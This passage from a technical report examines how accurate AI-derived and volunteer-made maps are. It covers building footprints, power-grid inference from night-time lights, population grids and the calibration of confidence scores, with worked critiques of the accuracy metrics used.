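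Before any votes, the odds of a building are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Ama's "yes" multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and each "no" from Ben and Carla multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The final odds are 0.25 × 18 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 2, or a probability of 67%. A majority vote would have labelled the tile empty. Someone who answers "yes" on every tile has a multiplier of 1, so their votes don't change the odds.

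The method assumes that volunteers make mistakes independently of one another on tiles with the same true content, that each volunteer has the same error rates on every tile, and that volunteers mostly do better than guessing. It works poorly for volunteers who have labelled only a few tiles.

Misleading images break the first assumption. In the example with one bad tile in ten, the method would treat the unanimous wrong answers as correct and rate the volunteers about 90% accurate when their true accuracy is 80%. Uneven skill breaks the assumption of constant error rates. A volunteer who is good at spotting metal roofs but bad at spotting thatch gets one average rating, which is too high for villages with thatched roofs.

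### How accurate volunteers have been

In 2013, Geo-Wiki's developers compared answers from remote-sensing experts with those from other contributors. The two groups were about equally good at judging how much people had altered the land, but the experts were better at naming the type of land cover. Answers were more accurate when contributors answered consistently and said they were confident.

*Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment* (Groß, Herfort and colleagues, 2023) cites an F1 of at least 0.90 for MapSwipe's usual task of finding buildings. The study tested the app on a harder task, finding buildings damaged by the 2021 earthquake in Haiti. In the city of Les Cayes, 116 volunteers compared images from before and after the earthquake on 1,806 tiles, each about 40 metres wide. At least seven people judged each tile. To make the reference data, two people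 used a sharper version of the images to re-judge every tile and settled disagreements by discussion.

F1 was highest, at 0.63, when the team counted a tile as damaged if at least 35% of its volunteers had marked it. With seven votes, that means three people, one fewer than a majority. The team picked this threshold on the same tiles they used for scoring, so 0.63 is probably a slight overestimate. Because the reference came from the same images, it could not include damage that is invisible from above.

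The team first considered checking the volunteers against the damage map from Copernicus, the European Union's emergency mapping service. Its analysts had used satellite images with 50 cm pixels and published the map about 35 hours after the earthquake. At the 35% threshold, the volunteers and Copernicus both found damage on 54 tiles, Copernicus alone on 34, and the volunteers alone on 586. Scored against Copernicus, the volunteers would have had a precision of 8%. After looking at the sharper images, Groß and colleagues concluded that the Copernicus map was not good enough to serve as a reference. Scoring good volunteers against a professional map made from worse images can therefore greatly understate their precision.

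Volunteers had a more demanding task in *Power to the People* (Leonard, Wheeler and McCulloch, 2022), a project to locate rural homes for electricity planning. They drew a box around every home they saw in satellite images of Kenya, Uganda and Sierra Leone. Five people first looked at each tile. If none of them saw a home, the team dropped the tile. Otherwise, five more people looked at it. Between March and August 2020, volunteers on the citizen-science website Zooniverse drew 578,010 boxes on 74,802 tiles covering about 1,267 square kilometres.

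Software then merged boxes that were close together, and the team trained a detector on the merged boxes. To test the results, they drew their own boxes on 188 tiles and counted a box as correct if it overlapped one of theirs by at least 0.5.

| What the team tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every box that a volunteer drew | 49% | 93% |
| Merged boxes, where at least two people marked the spot | about 68% | 49% |
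| Detector trained on the merged boxes | 67% | 36% |

The 93% is misleading because the team counted every correct box separately. Suppose volunteers find 60 of 100 homes and eight people draw a box around each of those 60. The team's method would count 480 correct boxes and 40 misses, giving a recall of 92% even though volunteers missed 40% of the homes. The 49% for merged boxes is closer to what a planner needs to know.

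Recall over the whole area is probably lower, because the team drew the 188 test tiles at random from those where the software had found at least one group of five or more boxes. This excluded every tile on which volunteers had missed all the homes. The rule for dropping tiles also causes omissions. If each volunteer has a one-in-five chance of noticing a hut, all five will miss it about a third of the time. On the other hand, some volunteers did not rotate their boxes to fit the roofs, so the overlap rule rejected boxes that were good enough for counting homes.

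Volunteers did worst on crowded tiles, such as those of refugee camps, and disagreed on whether a cluster of small buildings was one home or several. The detector also did badly on crowded tiles, and it mistook some dark fences and hedges for roofs. Leonard and colleagues suggested showing crowded areas at a higher zoom and having volunteers check the detector's output.

### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

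Volunteers who check a detector's output start from its answer, and people tend to accept what a machine suggests. The harm this does depends first on how good the suggestions are.

Zanchetta (2024), in *Assessing the performance of AI-assisted mapping of building footprints for OSM*, tested fAIr's model after training it on hand-labelled images of 16 urban areas. HOT had released the tool without measuring how well its models worked after local training. In the preliminary results, the model did better in sparse or grid-like areas than in dense ones. It did best in refugee camps and worst on the edges of cities, and it did worse on cement roofs than on metal ones. fAIr kept whichever version of a model classified the most pixels correctly, a measure on which a nearly blank map can score well. Zanchetta set out to compare this measure with overlap and F1.

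Those scores measure the model's outlines before anyone corrects them, so they cannot show which errors a reviewer would leave uncorrected. The claim in NetHope's *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)* that the tool doubles mapping efficiency cannot show this either, because it is about speed.

Experiments have mostly found that people map faster, with about the same quality, when they review software's output instead of mapping by hand. In *Machine-Assisted Map Editing* (2019), researchers gave people a fixed time to map roads, either by tracing them or by approving roads that software had inferred. In a part of Indonesia that OpenStreetMap did not cover, the approved roads reached 1.7 times as many houses as the traced ones. In a part of Washington where the main roads were already on the map, people added 3.5 times as many roads by approving as by tracing. Error was comparable with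 and without the software in both places.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) ran a similar test for buildings. It planned four groups of more than 50 people each, made up of beginners and advanced mappers working on Uganda and the United States, who would use either a standard editor or RapiD, an editor that suggests AI-detected features. bo_hot (2021), reporting for HOT, wrote that beginners became much faster with suggestions, with no significant change in quality. Advanced mappers slowed down at first and then sped up, and were less willing to accept poor suggestions for the sake of speed.

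Comparable error does not show that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, because if the machine is about as accurate as a beginner, a reviewer who approves everything will also produce a map of comparable quality. A direct test would be to add false buildings to the suggestions, remove some real ones, and count how many of each the reviewers notice. People who work faster at the same error rate also make more errors in total. A beginner who draws 100 buildings an hour and gets ten wrong will get 30 wrong an hour at triple the speed. HOT warned that this could worsen its "validation bottleneck", the shortage of experienced people to check new data.

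One mapper who commented on bo_hot's post described feeling forced to map what the AI had found, and said the tools made it hard to report false detections. In *AI-assisted mapping*, HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, describes its experiment on this kind of behaviour. Thirty-seven student mappers in Ghana edited Meta's AI-detected roads in areas they knew. Some were given the same area without being told, so that the researchers could compare their edits. HeiGIT has described the design but not yet the results. Each area covered about 7,900 square kilometres, far more than one person can inspect closely. A student may therefore have left a road unedited because they approved it or because they never looked at it, and the researchers will have to distinguish the two cases.

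Volunteers' deference to AI can also inflate an accuracy figure. In Westcott Wilkins and Wilkins's *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, volunteers refined AI-made habitat maps covering 70,000 patches of land in the United Kingdom. The reported accuracy of 88% is measured against machine-learning datasets. People who start from a machine's map tend to agree with machine-made data, so the figure is weak evidence that the habitats are mapped correctly.

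An organiser can reduce the problem by asking volunteers for their own answer before showing them the machine's, and by also giving them tiles to check where the machine found nothing.

### What remote volunteers cannot know

Someone looking at an image from another continent may recognise a roof but not know whether it covers a home, a school or a grain store. This partly explains the disagreement over clusters of buildings in *Power to the People*, and more votes from people equally far away would not settle it.

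Local mappers can check outlines that volunteers elsewhere have traced. Under HOT's plan, described in The Audacious Project's *Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team* (2020), remote volunteers would draw the outlines, and local volunteers with basic smartphones would check them and add village names, clinics and schools. This division suits both groups because tracing roofs takes many hours but little local knowledge.

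Relying on local people also has drawbacks. Leonard and colleagues chose online volunteers partly because people in the study regions already had less free time, and unpaid mapping would have taken more of it. Local volunteers are likely to know only their own district, so places that no remote volunteer understands may have no local mapper either. Local volunteers' answers also need checking. In *Validating Crowdsourced Building Data*, Artese, Varini and colleagues (2026) had experts review forms that high school students had filled in for about 400 buildings in Udine, Italy. The review also helped the team find problems in the survey's design.

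### AI models as reviewers

Another response to the shortage of reviewers is to have a second AI model check the map. See and colleagues tried ChatGPT on 100 Picture Pile images from Haiti in which at least four of six volunteers had seen hurricane damage. Its F1 score averaged 0.85 over five runs. This selection implies that all 100 images were labeled "damaged", in which case the test could not reveal false alarms. A model that always answered "damaged" would have scored a perfect 1, and an F1 of 0.85 would mean that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the damaged images. Choosing images on which volunteers agreed also left out the hard ones.

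See and colleagues propose that a model and volunteers classify the same images, and that the database keep the answers on which they agree. Over time, the model would take the easy images and leave the difficult ones to people. The plan also lets volunteers ask the model questions while they work, but if they follow its advice, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence.

In *UniMap-Verify*, Yang, Mou and colleagues (2026) built a model specifically for checking maps. It compares a tile of building outlines from OpenStreetMap with an aerial image and scores how badly the two disagree. Examples of outdated maps are scarce, so the team trained it without them, using matching pairs and false pairs made by combining one place's map with another place's image.

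A city map paired with an image of a forest is too easy to reject, so the team had a general-purpose AI model tag each image by building density, street layout and surroundings. As training went on, they took more of the false pairs from images with the same tags, which pushed the model being trained to compare where the buildings stand. A separate part of the system stores typical map patterns with the image features that usually accompany them, and raises the score when an image departs from the features expected for its map.

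The team tested the model on tiles from 42 cities and regions. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a mismatched pair gets a worse score than a matching one. Guessing gives 50%. The model reached 65%, 81% and 80% on three sets of images. When they trained it only on Europe and North America, it reached 77% in Africa, 79% in Asia and Australia, and 90% in South America. The model is far from reliable, though it did better than the other methods they tried.

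A model like this is more useful for deciding where people should look than for passing or failing a map. On the set with the best F1, it caught 76% of mismatched tiles with a precision of 81%, but about half of the test tiles were mismatched. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 18% of the correct tiles. At the same rates, if only 500 of a map's 10,000 tiles were wrong, the model would flag about 2,070 tiles, of which 380 would be wrong, a precision of 18%. A person who checked the flagged tiles would still find nearly four times as many errors as one who checked the same number at random, but would miss the other 120 wrong tiles.

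Training would be harder in countries with poor maps. Yang and colleagues used existing labels to select pairs in which the map and the image agreed. Where OpenStreetMap contains only a third of the buildings, most tiles with buildings do not match their image, and there may be no labels to sort them with. The model also checks the map against the image, so it can miss the mapmaker's mistakes if both used the same old image.

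### When the image is generated

Volunteers, experts and AI reviewers all assume that the image shows a real place. On 30 July 2026, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth that let users generate pictures from its satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google withdrew it the next day.

Before Google rolled back the tool, the news agency AFP tested it and got fake satellite images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and floods across Bangladesh (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026). *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) reports that the investigator Henk van Ess used the tool to insert a nuclear reactor that does not exist. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images from conflicts, said people were already using the tool to invent military positions and relabel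 buildings as schools.

Google said the generated pictures carried SynthID, an invisible digital watermark, and acknowledged that people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. The watermark does not help a volunteer who sees only a tile on a phone, unless the organiser has scanned the image first.

The tool made new pictures, and the reports do not describe any change to the stored imagery that other users see. The risk to map checking is therefore greatest when volunteers receive images second-hand, such as a screenshot sent as proof that a village exists. Organisers can avoid most of this risk by loading tiles directly from the image provider and recording the source and date of each one. Comparing a suspicious tile with another provider's image from the same month would also expose many fakes, though remote areas may not have one. Google plans to bring the feature back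 with stricter safeguards (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*).

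## Field surveys and utility records as a check

Most of the checks so far rely on images, which cannot show whether a wire carries electricity or how many families share a roof. People on the ground can find out, and checkers get their evidence from surveys or from records kept for another purpose, such as a utility's list of its transformers. Transformers lower the voltage of power from medium-voltage lines for use in homes, so a transformer's location is good evidence that a line runs nearby. Such records have been the main test of gridfinder, the map of medium-voltage lines inferred from night-time lights and roads.

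### How gridfinder infers a power line

Facebook developed the original method after trying and failing to detect medium-voltage lines in daytime satellite images. Poles came in too many shapes, and trees and shadows hid them. Arderne, Zorn and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive mapping of the global power system using open data*, extended the method to the whole world. Their tool finds places that probably use grid electricity, then works out how lines might reach them:

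1. Combine twelve monthly images of night-time lights and keep the 70th percentile for each pixel. A fire that burns for one month drops out, while a town that is lit all year remains.
2. Subtract the brightness of the surroundings from each pixel, so that a dim village in dark country stands out. Keep the pixels that are still above a threshold.
3. Remove pixels where nobody lives and those on ice or steep slopes. The remaining pixels are the targets.
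4. Start at one target and spread outwards over a grid of cells, each with a cost of crossing it. On reaching another target, mark the cheapest route back as a power line. Continue until the network reaches every target.

The algorithm picks the path with the lowest total weight. Cells that contain a power line in OpenStreetMap have a weight of 0, motorway cells 0.10, minor-road cells 0.17 and cells without a road 1.00. To reach a village 10 km away over open country, the algorithm would therefore follow a minor road for up to 58 km rather than cut straight across, though a utility might well build the straight line. Arderne and colleagues called the weights arbitrary and accepted that lines often leave the road, but judged that most follow one.

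The method also assumes that every settlement with detectable light is on the grid and all others are off it. The satellite passes at about 2 a.m., so it mostly records lights left on all night. According to Facebook, the most common error was choosing the wrong route when two were equally plausible. Missing a settlement is a more serious error because it can leave a whole rural branch of the network off the map.

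### One map, several accuracy figures

Arderne and colleagues compared their map with 16 real networks in 14 countries, from Burundi to the Netherlands. They divided each network's area into cells 15 km wide and recorded whether each cell contained a line.

| | Network data show a line | Network data show no line |
|---|---|---|
| gridfinder shows a line | 8,832 | 2,760 |
| gridfinder shows no line | 5,938 | 17,270 |

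The gridfinder map was right in 75% of the 34,800 cells, the accuracy figure that later papers quote. A map showing no lines would have been right in 58%. Precision was 76% and recall 60%, so gridfinder missed four out of ten cells that had a line.

Results varied by country, but not in step with income. *This Little Light of Mine* (Correa, Shah and Taneja, 2021) reports 88% accuracy in Kenya. Accuracy was lower in Queensland and Western Australia than elsewhere; everyone there has electricity, but the countryside emits little light. Precision was above 50% for every network, but nearly half of the cells with a predicted line in a given country could still have none.

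The project's partners have also published a figure of about 70%, but they describe it differently. ESMAP's *Derived map of global electricity transmission and distribution lines* (2020), the World Bank's catalogue entry for the map, calls it accuracy at 1 km. Facebook reported that predicted routes lie within 1 km of known lines about 70% of the time, which is a form of precision. The World Bank's *Using night lights to map electrical grid infrastructure* reports that an early test in Uganda found about 70% of the real lines, which is recall. A planner needs to know which measure the 70% refers to.

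### How cell size changes the score

Cell size can affect a map's score as much as the map's quality does. Suppose a real line runs due north, and the map shows it 3 km too far east along its whole length. The map scores 100% if both lines fall in the same column of cells, but every predicted cell is wrong if they fall in neighbouring columns.

| Cell width | Chance that both lines fall in the same column |
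|---|---|
| 1 km | 0% |
| 5 km | 40% |
| 15 km | 80% |
| 50 km | 94% |

With 1 km cells, the map puts the whole line in the wrong place, yet its overall accuracy is 98.7% (148 of 150 columns) because nearly all the columns are empty. This is why ESMAP's 70% at 1 km and the 75% at 15 km are not directly comparable.

Arderne and colleagues tried cells from 500 metres to 100 km wide and recommended 15 km because they wanted an overlap above 50%, a rule of thumb from research on detecting objects in images. At 15 km, the overlap is 8,832 out of 17,530 cells, or 50.4%. The team chose this size partly because the map passes at it, so passing is weak evidence of quality. A 15 km cell covers 225 square kilometres and may contain dozens of villages, so a correct cell does not show which of them are near the line.

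### Kenya's transformers and a 5 km tolerance

A checker can accept any predicted line within a set distance of a real one, instead of using cells. Correa and colleagues took this approach in Kenya, where the national utility had given them the locations of more than 57,000 transformers. They drew a 5 km zone around every line that gridfinder predicted and a 600-metre circle around every transformer, and counted a transformer as found if its circle touched a zone.

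Gridfinder found 48,011 sites and missed 608, a recall of 98.7%, but a transformer could be 5.6 km from the nearest predicted line and still count as found. If a district of 10,000 square kilometres had 500 km of predicted lines, spaced far enough apart that the zones around them did not overlap, about 56% of the district would be within that distance of a line.

| Tolerance on each side of the line | Share of the district within it |
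|---|---|
| 100 m | 1% |
| 1 km | 10% |
| 5 km | 50% |
| 5.6 km | 56% |

At the tolerance used in Kenya, more than half of the transformers would count as found even if they were scattered across the district at random. Real transformers, like the predicted lines, tend to be near towns and roads, so a map that put a line along every main road might also score very well. A fair test would compare gridfinder with such a map.

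The team's justification for choosing 5 km was also slightly circular, because it relied on gridfinder's own estimate that 97% of the world's people live within 10 km of a medium-voltage line.

The design cannot measure precision. The team counted found sites, missed sites, and 15,431 places outside both the predicted zones and the transformer circles. It had no category for predicted zones without transformers, which is where false lines would show up. Extra false lines could therefore raise gridfinder's score but not lower it.

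The study was designed to recover the missed sites, not to evaluate gridfinder. A model trained on daily light readings and population recognised 78% of the 608 sites, compared with 73% using annual light data alone. Population was one of the strongest predictors, so the model may have worked partly by separating inhabited places from empty ones.

### The same transformers on a finer grid

The later study *PowerScour* (Correa, Shah and colleagues, 2022) used the same transformers with a much stricter rule, counting a cell of about 450 metres as electrified only if it contained a transformer or a small independent grid. It left out uninhabited cells and compared four ways of finding electrified places from night-time lights. One was gridlight, a version of gridfinder that the company Village Data Analytics updates with new light data. The test used gridlight's lit targets, not its predicted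 lines.

The table gives the results for 2017, when 63% of the cells in the sample were electrified. The last row, which is not from the study, shows what a map would score if it marked every cell as electrified.

| Method | Light data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gridlight | Monthly | 97% | 35% | 0.52 |
| GDESSA | Yearly | 86% | 49% | 0.62 |
| HREA | Daily | 85% | 63% | 0.72 |
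| PowerScour | Daily | 75% | 88% | 0.81 |
| Every cell marked | None | 63% | 100% | 0.77 |

When gridlight marked a cell as electrified, it was almost always right, but between 2013 and 2017 it detected only 21% to 35% of the cells with a transformer. Part of the difference from the earlier 98.7% comes from comparing targets with lines, but much of it probably comes from using 450-metre cells instead of a tolerance of several kilometres.

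PowerScour had the best F1, though it was only slightly better than the score from marking every cell. Its precision and recall imply that it also marked about half of the cells that had no transformer. Some of these may not be real errors, because a transformer can serve homes 600 metres away and so may power houses in the next cell. The 450-metre rule is therefore probably too strict, though the 5 km rule was too lenient.

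The scores for earlier years may be too high for a different reason. The team trained PowerScour on 2017 data and also tested it on 2013 to 2016, arguing that nothing could leak between the years because each had its own light data. But most places that were lit in 2017 were already lit in 2016, so a model trained on a cell's 2017 data would have had an advantage if tested on the same cell in an earlier year.

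Every method did worst in the countryside, which made up 96% of the cells. In the least populated third of rural cells, none reached an F1 of 0.6. Elsewhere, most methods had an F1 close to 1. A neural network trained on expensive daytime images with 50 cm pixels did about the same as PowerScour in 2017, with an F1 of 0.784 against 0.785 on the same test areas.

### What night-time lights miss

*Assessment of Systematic Errors in Mapping Electricity Access Using Night-Time Lights* (Raji, Taneja and Williams, 2024) used records of individual electricity meters in Rwanda to find out which electrified places are hardest to detect. The records covered about 430,000 meters and included where each one was, when the utility had installed it and how much electricity the customer had bought.

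The model tended to miss places that had only recently got power, had few electricity meters or bought little electricity. The total amount bought mattered most. The model did not miss any cell with more than 140 meters. New connections in poor villages are therefore the least likely to appear on a map made from lights, although people tracking electrification most want to see them.

The study also shows how much a reference depends on the type of record. The meters fell in about 18,100 cells of the night-time light grid, while the transformers in the Rwandan records fell in only 1,200. A checker with only the transformer records would have counted roughly 17,000 cells with working meters as unelectrified.

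Combining records can distort them too. The utility kept locations and installation dates in separate files, and many meters appeared in only one. In Ngoma district, only 39 of the 16,282 meters with a location also had an installation date, compared with 77,637 of 79,043 in Gasabo, part of the capital, Kigali. Kigali's three districts held 26% of the meters with a location but 39% of those left after the merger, so the final set overrepresents the city. Raji and colleagues thought the merger was unlikely to introduce bias because all 30 districts were still represented.

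The study's accuracy scores, including an F1 of up to 0.89, come from an easy comparison. Because the records were incomplete, a cell with no meter on record might still have had power, so the team took its unelectrified examples only from forest and open water. The test included no villages without electricity. It therefore shows that a model can tell an electrified settlement from forest or water, but not that it can tell one from an unelectrified settlement.

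This also weakens the finding that models transfer well between countries. A model trained in Kenya had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on electrified and unelectrified cells) of about 80% in Rwanda, compared with 84% for a model trained there. Raji and colleagues concluded that local training data may not be necessary. But forests and lakes are dark in both countries, so the result may not hold for distinguishing dim villages from unlit ones.

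A more realistic test in West Africa used mini-grids, which are small local networks with their own generators. The model detected 227 of 341 working mini-grids (67%). The ones it missed were smaller, averaging 46 kW of capacity against 105 kW for the ones it found. When the unelectrified examples were all water, balanced accuracy was 75%, which implies false alarms at about 17% of them. When the team instead used communities awaiting mini-grids and away from known power lines, balanced accuracy fell to 63%, which implies false alarms at about 41%. Some of those communities may already have had diesel generators, and the power-line data had gaps, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably somewhat lower.

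Lights can also be misleading in bright places. Gas flares and industrial lighting inflate the readings in Nigeria's oil regions, especially Rivers State (*OpenHamoye*, 2026). Arderne and colleagues found that they had overestimated access in cities, where streetlights and factories shine whether or not nearby homes have power, and underestimated it in the countryside. The satellite sensor also barely registers the blue light that LED lamps emit, so Raji and colleagues expect errors to grow as towns replace older lamps.

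An official figure can be a misleading check on a model if the two measure different things. In Ethiopia, Arderne and colleagues' model estimated that 35% of people had electricity, well below the World Bank's 44%. But the World Bank's figure included people with off-grid power, such as solar panels. A survey put grid access alone at 33%, close to the model's estimate. In Pakistan and Libya, however, the model was clearly wrong, since it put access near 100% when the official rate was about 70%.

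### What has come after gridfinder

ESMAP updated its catalogue entry for Gridfinder's global map in August 2025, but the release year is still 2020. Anyone can rerun the code from carderne's *gridfinder* page with newer data on lights and roads, but the page does not mention a newer global map. Villages that joined the grid after 2020 are missing unless a user has rebuilt the map. Gridlight, which Village Data Analytics has used in more than 14 countries, fills part of this gap. Gridlight's reported balanced accuracy was 82% in Nigeria's Nasarawa State, 72% in Ondo State and 61% in Mozambique. Guessing would achieve 50%.

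Other methods detect the equipment itself. Wang, Majumdar and Rajagopal (2023), in *Geospatial mapping of distribution grid with machine learning and publicly-accessible multi-modal data*, trained a system in California to find poles and wires in street-view photographs and connect them along roads. They then tested it, without retraining, in five districts of Kampala, Nairobi and Lagos. With a tolerance of 20 metres, its average precision was 96.5% and its recall 75.5%.

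Those figures are much more informative than a high score at 5 km, but they apply only to city districts with street-view coverage. The team also made the African reference maps by correcting a World Bank dataset using street-view and satellite images. A line not visible from the street might be missing from both the reference and the system's output, so true recall is probably lower than reported.

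### Houses in informal settlements

Field surveys can test building maps in the same way. In 2023 Jordane Provin, a student intern at the Swiss university EPFL, compared the Google, Microsoft and Ecopia outlines with surveyed maps of four informal settlements, Azito and Williamsville in Abidjan and Mathare and Mukuru in Nairobi (*Performance Assessment of Remote Sensing Algorithms to Extract Building Footprints*). Mappers had drawn the 4,057 buildings in the reference maps on images with 30 cm pixels, then walked the sites with GPS devices to correct the outlines.

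The Google and Ecopia maps got the total built-up area roughly right but were much less reliable on individual buildings. They usually showed too few buildings and made them too large because they merged neighbours. If ten homes of 20 square metres share walls and a map shows them as one outline of 200 square metres, the built-up area is right but the building count is nine too low. The outlines were also more rectangular and neatly aligned than the real buildings, so the settlements looked more planned than they are.

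Google's map came closest on the number of buildings and their average size, while Ecopia's outlines matched individual buildings best. On Provin's measure of shape accuracy, Ecopia scored 80–95%, Google about 75% and Microsoft about 60%. In Mukuru, Microsoft's map showed 7 buildings where the survey recorded 1,473.

Merged outlines matter most to anyone who estimates population from building counts. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Gridded Population Estimates in Slums* describes a WorldPop population grid that starts from Ecopia's footprints and average household size. Merging ten homes into one could remove most of their residents from that estimate.

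Four settlements in two cities are too few to rank the products across Africa. The comparison may also favour Ecopia, whose outlines came from the same image source as the reference map, while Google's and Microsoft's came from another. Two images of the same place rarely line up perfectly, and an offset of a few metres can stop a small house from matching. Provin analysed the two groups separately to allow for this. Microsoft's images dated from 2014 to 2020, and some of the buildings may not have existed then, although the settlements did.

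### Counting people before a dam floods their land

Population grids, which spread census totals over small cells, are hard to check because few people count the residents of a rural area between censuses. Dam builders sometimes have to count them, since they must resettle everyone who lives where the reservoir will be. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) used resettlement records from 307 dam projects in 35 countries to test five global grids. For each dam, they compared the reported number of resettled people with the number each grid placed in the flooded area. All five grids showed too few people, and the closest showed only about half as many as the records.

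The records are useful because they were not made to test maps, and the people who compiled them had to deal with actual households. But the flooded land is not typical countryside. Suppose a grid spreads a district's 100,000 people evenly over its 1,000 square kilometres, and a reservoir covers 50 square kilometres of fertile valley where 15,000 of them live. The grid puts 5,000 people there, a shortfall of 67%, although its total for the district is right. The dam test is therefore good evidence that grids put rural people in the wrong places, but weaker evidence that they undercount the rural population as a whole.

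The reported numbers may also be wrong. Families have a reason to register extra members if compensation depends on household size, and a developer has a reason to leave out tenants and seasonal residents. The villages are under water, so nobody can go back to check.

### What records leave out

Utilities record what they built and whom they bill. Their files usually leave out illegal connections, private generators and solar panels, so a checker who uses them as ground truth will count some homes with electricity as having none. The checker can also count homes without electricity as having it. Facebook noted that some lines no longer carry power, and Arderne and colleagues found villages with a line where very few households had a connection.

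Utility records can have gaps even in rich countries. Wang and colleagues tested their system on five Californian cities and detected 347 poles missing from the utility's map, which they confirmed by looking at images. Adding those poles to the reference raised average precision from 83% to 89%, so about a third of the apparent false positives had been errors in the reference.

Public grid maps vary even more in completeness. The *Africa* grid map on energydata.info, which the site calls the most complete open one for the continent, is much more complete for some countries than for others. It also includes planned lines, and unless these are removed, an AI-derived map will appear to omit lines that do not exist yet. In the Kakuma and Kalobeyei camps, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues mapped low-voltage networks in areas that the existing dataset covered only sparsely.

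Records also go out of date. The newest transformer in the Kenyan files dates from 2017, so anyone comparing a newer map with them should first limit the map to what existed in that year. This isn't possible with gridfinder because its single layer is undated.

Most utility files are not public. Raji and colleagues could not publish their meter and transformer locations because the data are sensitive. Other researchers can rerun the PowerScour code, but without the transformer file they cannot repeat its test or try a different distance tolerance. A utility that will not release its records could still run the comparison itself and publish the counts of matches, misses and false alarms at several tolerances.

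Like OpenStreetMap, an incomplete list of transformers can still give a fair estimate of recall for the kinds of places it contains, but not of precision. Estimating precision requires visits to randomly chosen points on the predicted lines. Gridfinder's lines mostly follow roads, so a team could check many of these points from a car. The lines it misses are harder to check because some cross open country where there is no road.

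## Confidence scores, error ranges and limits of use

Volunteers, surveys and utility records all supply evidence from outside the map. Many maps also include information about their own reliability, such as a score for each building. This information is free and covers every mapped place, but it comes from the same model that made the mistakes.

### How Open Buildings gets its scores

A building's confidence score in Open Buildings is the average of the scores that Google's model gave to the pixels in its outline. For the first version, Sirko and colleagues started with 36 billion outlines, because the same house appears in several overlapping images from different dates. Software grouped the overlapping outlines and kept the best one in each group, judged by score and image quality. It also removed some outlines where overlapping images disagreed. This removes false detections, but it could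 also remove a house built after one image was taken and before another.

Google then drops candidates that score below 0.65, because low-scoring candidates are more likely to be rocks or bushes. Chamberlain and colleagues give the cut-off for the 2022 version as 0.60, so a village's building count could fall between versions even if no buildings were demolished.

Only detected buildings have confidence scores. If a thatched house blends into the trees and its pixels average 0.3, it is left out of the published file, and the map looks the same as it would if no house were there. Users can raise the score cut-off but can't lower it to recover the house. If a village has 100 houses and the map shows 60 of them, each with a score of 0.95, the average score is high even though the map misses 40% of the houses.

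Maps that classify every pixel can also give confidence values where they did not find the feature being mapped. WorldCereal, the cropland map that experts checked at 50,000 random sites, gives them for non-cropland pixels, so users can look for places that the model nearly marked as cropland. According to Sialelli and colleagues, WorldCereal's makers warn that the confidence value "does not reflect actual accuracy".

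### Choosing a cut-off

Google publishes a file of its regional cut-offs for 80%, 85% and 90% precision, with one set per download tile. For the tile that includes Sabu Raijua, an island district in Indonesia, the cut-offs are 0.651, 0.714 and 0.752. A mapper quoted them in an OpenStreetMap forum thread, *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, after noticing that some buildings proposed for import scored below 0.752. Google recommends that mappers adding its building data to OpenStreetMap start with buildings above the 90% cut-off.

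The 90% precision applies to all detections above the cut-off as a group. Precision can be much lower among detections between two cut-offs. For example, if a tile has 100,000 detections above the 80% cut-off and 80,000 above the 90% cut-off, the first group contains 80,000 real buildings and the second 72,000. The 20,000 detections between the cut-offs therefore include only 8,000 real buildings, or 40%. With Sabu Raijua's cut-offs, a detection that scored 0.70 would fall in this range. These counts are invented, but Google's file lists the actual counts for each tile, so users can repeat the calculation.

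Sirko and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its overlap with the reference outline was at least 0.5, so some of the "false" detections in such a calculation are real houses with badly drawn outlines. The cut-offs are therefore too strict for someone who only wants to know whether a building exists.

Each cut-off also covers a larger area than it appears to. Google's tiles come from a grid that divides the Earth into 1,536 cells, averaging about 330,000 square kilometres each, slightly more than Côte d'Ivoire. One cut-off may therefore apply to a capital city, a forest and a stretch of desert. The file lists how many checked detections each cut-off is based on, and a user should look at that number first.

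Using one cut-off for a whole continent is even cruder. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* kept Google's buildings in Africa if they scored at least 0.7, and GRID3's settlements if their published probability of being false was below 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 gives a precision between 80% and 85% in Sabu Raijua's tile, but the precision could be higher or lower elsewhere.

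### Testing whether scores are calibrated

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often detections are correct, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. To test this, a checker groups detections by score, finds what share of each group is correct, and compares that share with the group's average score.

| Average score in the group | Detections checked | Real buildings | Share real | Gap |
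|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. Researchers often use 15 groups.

Testing confidence scores requires up-to-date reference data. *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026) found that maps made from later images generally had higher recall but lower precision when compared with older reference data. That lower precision would make accurate confidence scores look overconfident.

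A total can also be far off when the calibration error is small. In the earlier district, 18,000 of the 20,000 cells marked as built contain buildings, as do 9,800 (1%) of the 980,000 marked empty. Suppose the model gives each cell in the first group a 90% chance of containing a building and each cell in the second a 0.5% chance. The expected calibration error is about 0.005, which looks excellent, but the model's probabilities add up to 22,900 built cells when there are 27,800, a shortfall of 18%. For this reason, Sialelli and colleagues recommend testing calibration separately for each class when users will add up areas.

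### Do scores stay calibrated in new places?

In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran a published model, trained on about 5,000 samples from the United States, unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries. They compared the results with existing crop maps, which contain errors of their own. Average accuracy was 65% in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe.

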